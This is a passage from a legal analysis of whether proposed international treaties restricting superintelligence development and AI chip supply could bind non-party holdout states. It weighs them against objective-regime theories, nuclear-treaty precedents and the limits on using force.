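Miotti's draft is the most conventional. Any state may join, and the duties fall on "each State Party". Parties must report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI, and the draft does not limit this to suspects on their own territory. A state outside the treaty could therefore be reported to the Council, but the Council's power over that state would come from the UN Charter rather than the treaty.

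The If Anyone Builds It draft relies mainly on controlling supply. Under Article VI, parties may not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, without permission from a new international agency, which would normally refuse sales to non-parties. As with the coffee agreement, a non-party loses trade without coming under any legal duty.

Parts of Article I go further. Some computing would be acceptable only under international supervision, and "only Parties to the Treaty" may carry it out or own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. For a state without such chips, this adds little to the sales ban. But if a non-party already has a data centre full of them, the provision seems to forbid it to keep its own property, and only the theory of objective regimes could make that ban binding on it.

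The inspection rules have a similar ambiguity. The agency may ask non-parties for information, which they need not provide. But when it orders an inspection, "the nation in which the site is present" must open the site within 24 hours. The surrounding paragraphs refer to "the Party being inspected", so the better reading is that only parties have to let inspectors in.

Article XII goes furthest, allowing a party to take "Protective Actions" against a state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", that is trying to build superintelligence "in violation of" the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attack, and are normally a last resort after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that never accepted the treaty can violate it only if the treaty binds outsiders. But the drafters, who admit that they are "not well-versed in international law",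 may have used "in violation of" only to describe a type of activity. They also rely on the right of self-defence, which would not depend on the treaty.

A state that leaves the treaty, unlike one that never joined, has agreed to terms for its exit. Article XV requires it to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Under the same article, the state remains open to Protective Actions after it leaves. This is not absurd, since the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to continue some obligations after a state withdraws, but it is doubtful that a state can validly agree in advance to an attack on its territory.

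### A monitored site in a willing country

The three examples that follow are invented. They start with the one most like the older treaties.

Suppose Iceland and thirty other states sign a treaty on a large computing site near Reykjavik, with international inspectors permanently stationed there. Nobody may use the site for a training run above 10^24 FLOP, and nobody may attack it or interfere with the inspectors' equipment. Customers from any country may rent computing time for other work.

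The treaty covers a specific site, so it meets the first of Waldock's criteria and fits Klein's idea of a treaty on the status of territory. But the chips matter more than the land, which weakens the treaty's link to territory. Unlike an island, the chips can be moved, and Iceland could ship them elsewhere and sell them. A rule that still applied to the chips after a sale would be a rule about goods, which no theory of objective regimes covers.

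**Territorial competence.** Iceland is sovereign over the land and has joined the treaty, so this condition is easily met.

**General interest.** If the monitoring prevents a dangerous training run, every state benefits. But monitoring one site makes little difference if a company can do the same training at an unmonitored one. A state outside the treaty could argue that the parties mainly wanted a trustworthy place to rent out chips. Waldock's draft relied on a treaty's terms and the circumstances in which states made it, and a court would probably accept a clearly stated public purpose.

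Waldock's time limit would bind any outsider that let it run out without protesting. Klein's test depends more on which states stayed silent. A country with a large AI industry and customers at the site could be expected to object to rules it disliked, but the silence of a country with no AI industry would prove very little.

Under McNair's semi-legislative theory, thirty-one states might be enough at first if they included the main AI powers, but the treaty would still need general acceptance afterwards. If Iceland had also granted the inspectors a lasting right over the land, McNair could call that part of the treaty dispositive.

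The site is therefore a fairly good candidate for an objective regime, but the status would add little because, as with the canals, general law already imposes most of the same obligations on outsiders. Other states may not bomb Icelandic territory in peacetime, and a foreign customer has to accept the rental terms.

One gap is computer espionage, because lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks international law by reading data on another state's computers without damaging them. A treaty status that protected the inspectors' equipment from all interference would clearly forbid spying on it in this way. But it would be hard to show that states outside the treaty had accepted this rule by staying silent, since governments rarely discuss their spying in public.

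The other gap also arises in the case of the strait. If Iceland lets a company owned by an outside government run a forbidden training job at the site, that government could be in breach only because of the site's status.

### A ban on large training runs

Suppose that China and the United States agree to ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and sixty other states join the treaty. One state with large data centres, the holdout, refuses to join. It objects before the treaty comes into force, repeats its objection every year and continues training above the limit.

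**Link to a place.** The treaty bans an activity wherever it happens, so it fits neither Waldock's draft, which deliberately left out general law-making treaties, nor Klein's theory, which is about the status of a territory. The link cannot rest on the fact that every training run happens somewhere, because the same is true of every human activity. A supporter who argued on that basis that the treaty gives a status to every data centre on Earth would have to accept that a treaty on tax or marriage is also about places.

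**Territorial competence.** The supporter's reply also weakens the supporter's own case, because the holdout is sovereign over the land under its data centres. Waldock and Klein require the territorial state to take part, which gives the holdout a veto. The Antarctic Treaty's parties, by contrast, could say that every state with a claim to the continent had joined.

Perhaps the competence could come from technical leadership instead. The United States and China have most of the advanced AI companies, and other states might attribute to them the power to settle the matter for everyone. Scher and colleagues would give control of the agreement to a council that initially has only those two members, because this reflects "the underlying geopolitical realities". Jiménez de Aréchaga would have likened this arrangement to the Concert of Europe. The If Anyone Builds It draft spreads power more widely,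 with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for elected states, but a state outside the treaty would still have no vote.

**General interest.** The strongest argument for applying the ban to outside states is that it serves a general interest. If its supporters are right about the danger, no treaty has served a more general one. A state outside the treaty may dispute the danger, and it can point to drawbacks that Scher and colleagues themselves accept, including lost benefits from better AI and losses to industry.

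A state outside the treaty can also complain that the ban is unequal. States could keep using existing models, the best of which are American and Chinese, but a country that had not yet trained a model of that standard could never lawfully catch up. The United States and China can answer that they have the most to lose from a halt, since they are closest to building more advanced models. Both points are reasonable, which again raises De Luna's question of who decides.

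Under Waldock's proposal, a state with data centres that refused to join an AI treaty and protested against it would not be bound. Klein's theory could bind that state only if other states can attribute competence to the treaty's parties on its behalf.

The treaty has 62 parties, including the two states that matter most. That is four more than the Antarctic Treaty has, but 131 members of the United Nations have not joined. Acceptance is far from general, so under the remaining theory, McNair's, the treaty could not yet bind the holdout. It might do so after some years if nearly every other state accepted the ban, possibly even over the holdout's protests.

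Customary law would work in much the same way but would probably exempt the holdout as a persistent objector. A custom would also be hard to prove. Most governments will never do a training run above 10^24 FLOP because they have no reason to pay for one, and under the *Lotus* case that kind of abstention is not evidence of a customary rule.

The numerical limit is another obstacle. A ban on building superintelligence is a simple general rule, and states could come to accept it as custom. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is more like the technical details that Franckx thought unsuited to custom in fisheries law. The limit will also have to change, since better methods let developers get more out of the same amount of computing. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the agency's director-general change the limit immediately in an emergency, for thirty days. If custom bound the holdout to 10^24 and the agency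 then lowered the limit to 10^23, anyone claiming that the new limit bound the holdout would have to explain how it had accepted the change so quickly.

### An agency that wants recognition

Finally, suppose that the same treaty creates an international AI agency. The holdout invites an agency official to discuss membership. During the visit, the holdout's police injure the official and confiscate the agency's equipment. The agency asks for compensation, recognition as a legal person, and access to the holdout's data centres.

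An AI treaty would have no link to a place, apart from its agency's headquarters. Waldock's draft excluded treaties that create organizations, and Klein's theory does not cover them either.

**Territorial competence** matters only for the request to inspect. The data centres are on the holdout's territory, so the agency needs that state's permission to enter.

**General interest.** An agency that prevents a catastrophe serves everyone. However, its 62 founders are fewer than a third of the UN's present members, whereas in the Bernadotte case the International Court relied on the fact that the vast majority of states had founded the UN.

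The holdout can declare that it does not recognize the agency. Signing agreements with the agency or hiring the agency's experts will make it harder for the holdout to claim later that the agency does not exist. Inviting the official may already have weakened its position slightly.

Less ambitiously, the agency could try suing in the holdout's courts to get its equipment back. In *Arab Monetary Fund v Hashim* (1991), Britain's highest court let an organization that Britain had never joined sue in England, because the law of a member state had made it a corporation. If one of the AI agency's members incorporated it under its own law, the holdout's courts might treat the agency like any foreign company, though they would not have to. Compensation for the injury is simpler, because the official's own state can claim it in the traditional way.

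Under both Krylov's view of the United Nations and McNair's view of South West Africa, however, the agency would need the consent of a state outside the treaty to inspect it.

A treaty agency can put pressure on states outside the treaty even without a right to inspect them. According to Schweisfurth, the supervisory board under the 1961 drugs convention can ask an outside government to explain itself and call on it to change its policies. The government has no duty to answer, but if its answer is unsatisfactory, the board can report it to the parties and to other UN bodies. An AI agency with the same powers and good satellite pictures could put strong pressure on a state that refused to join.

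The table gives the result for each case under the three theories.

| Theory | Monitored site in Iceland | Ban on training runs | AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldock | Binds outsiders that do not object in time | Does not bind the holdout: no particular place, no consent from the territorial state, and a protest | Outside his draft |
| Klein | Binds outsiders that stay silent when a protest was to be expected | Does not bind the holdout, unless others can give the parties competence on its behalf | Outside his theory |
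| McNair | Possible, once other states generally accept it | Not with 62 parties; possible later | Outsiders may have to accept that it exists, but not its supervision |

### The problem of the single holdout

The training ban does worst under these tests, although it most needs to bind everyone. The fishing agreements could survive a few boats ignoring the rules, because the members still got most of the fish. But a halt to superintelligence might fail completely. In a post defending the proposed agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team writes that a single reckless project outside the treaty could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states".

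Partial membership might make things worse, because careful states would slow down while reckless ones carried on, and researchers could move to countries without restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

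These facts support a serious argument, based on consent, for binding the holdout. The pacta tertiis rule protects a state's freedom to run its own affairs, but an experiment that could kill people everywhere is not a purely domestic matter. Exempting the holdout because it refused the treaty would expose people in the other 192 UN member states to a risk they have not consented to.

Soviet lawyers made a similar argument about the Test Ban and Non-Proliferation treaties. A. P. Movchan and others cited the treaties' importance and the damage that outsiders could do, and also relied on the generally recognized principles in the treaties.

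Schweisfurth thought the first two reasons were good policy but did not create a duty. He accepted that generally recognized principles bind everyone, but said they do so through custom or other treaties, and that writing them into a new treaty does not extend the rest of that treaty to outsiders. If it did, outsiders would also be bound by provisions that were not generally recognized. The Soviet lawyer A. N. Talalaev agreed with him that the argument for binding outsiders this way would justify forcing rules on states against their will.

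Events under the two treaties mostly support this reply. France and China stayed out of the Test Ban Treaty and continued to test in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, relying on general international law. France had been a prompt and persistent objector. The Court never decided whether the tests were illegal, because France announced that it would stop and the judges treated that promise as binding.

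India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Other governments condemned India and Pakistan for testing theirs in 1998, but the Security Council urged the two to join the treaty, which suggests that it did not already bind them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and after its first nuclear test in 2006 the Council ordered it to follow the obligations that apply to parties. That order bound North Korea because it was a member of the United Nations, even though it said it had left the treaty.

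The UN Security Council could issue the same kind of order to a state that refuses to join the AI treaty. But Britain, France and Russia can each veto it, as can the United States and China, which lead the treaty. If the holdout is Britain, France or Russia, or a close ally of one of them, the Council probably won't issue the order.

Schweisfurth's point about unwanted provisions is especially strong for these treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. If the treaty's importance were enough to bind India, India would be bound by that inequality as well as by the aim of preventing nuclear war. If the AI drafts bound a holdout in the same way, it would take on many obligations, including limits on research and inspectors in its data centres.

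The argument from danger can also support opposite treaties. Suppose a second group of states sincerely believes the world will be safe only if responsible governments quickly build powerful AI to defend against criminals, and signs a treaty requiring every state to share chips for that purpose. If fear of catastrophe were enough to bind outsiders, each group could bind the other, and no state could obey both treaties. Some rule is needed to determine which group may legislate, and for Schweisfurth that rule is consent.

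His reply is less convincing if it means the holdout may do as it likes. The International Court held in the *Corfu Channel* case that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. A state must also take reasonable care to prevent serious environmental harm across its borders. Neither duty depends on a treaty about AI. Applying the second to AI would be a new step, but a small one if a training run really threatened people abroad.

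A treaty could then be evidence of what reasonable care involves. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court said that customary duties to prevent harm apply to states outside the climate treaties. It added that a non-party that does not cooperate as the parties do has the full burden of showing that its policies meet those duties. On the same reasoning, the holdout might have to show that its own precautions were good enough, though it would not have to obey the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

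That argument would be useful to the treaty's parties, but a court would need to know how dangerous the training was. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous AI. They chose a low limit to be safe, which is sensible in a treaty but makes it harder to prove that a state exceeding the limit was careless.

### What the parties can do anyway

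Most of the measures in the drafts do not need objective effect, because the parties would only be limiting their own dealings with the holdout. For example, the United States does not need the holdout's consent to stop American companies from selling it chips. The table separates these measures from those that would require something more.

| Measure against the holdout | Does it need objective effect? | Main legal limit |
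|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them | No | Trade agreements with the holdout |
| Refuse to rent it computing time | No | Trade agreements with the holdout |
| Ban imports of its AI services | No | Trade agreements with the holdout |
| Forbid the parties' own companies and citizens to help it | No | Their own constitutions and human rights law |
| Refuse visas to its researchers | No | Few |
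| Watch its data centres by satellite | No | Few |
| Stop performing a treaty obligation owed to it | Yes, unless the holdout has broken some other duty | The response must be proportionate |
| Sabotage, seize or bomb its chips | Objective effect would not be enough | The UN Charter's ban on force and the duty to respect its territory |

Trade agreements limit what the parties can do to the holdout. If it belongs to the World Trade Organization, it has rights against most of the parties, and it keeps those rights when they sign a treaty on AI. WTO rules have a security exception, which the parties would certainly invoke. Another outside state might also complain if it lost its supply of chips without ever having objected to anything.

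The MIRI team wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the treaty. A member state can make it a crime for its own citizens to do banned research abroad, and arrest them when they return. But it cannot send police into a country outside the treaty to arrest them, and it would need a further legal basis to prosecute that country's own citizens for work they did at home.

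The second-last row shows what practical difference objective effect would make. If the holdout is breaking a legal duty owed to the parties, they may take countermeasures, which means suspending duties they owe to it, such as a duty to let its airline land. If the holdout is breaking no duty, the parties may respond only with unfriendly acts that were already lawful.

Countermeasures may not include force, so even a training ban that bound every state would not by itself permit an attack on a data centre. The If Anyone Builds It draft therefore needs self-defence to justify such an attack. The UN Charter recognizes that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen. A training run is far from either, unless someone shows that it will produce a system that attacks other countries. In that case, the threatened states could defend themselves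 whether or not they had signed anything. Otherwise, an agreement among 62 states does not remove the holdout's protection under the Charter. The parties' promise not to treat such attacks as aggression binds only the parties.

Control over supply could be very effective without any of this. The MIRI team points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch them. Three firms, two Korean and one American, dominate the market for the memory these chips need. If the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outside country to make chips of the same standard. It also proposes rewarding states for joining, mainly with access to the coalition's supervised computers, and concludes that "partial adoption is not a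 deal-breaker".

The holdout in the example is the hardest case for this approach because it already has chips. The MIRI team expects those chips to lose value as they wear out and become obsolete, but that takes years. In the meantime, the holdout's engineers may learn to do more with them, and the team warns that a state which thinks it can finish first may rush to build superintelligence. A coalition that relies on restricting the chip supply would have to bring in the states with large stocks before it stopped selling to the rest.
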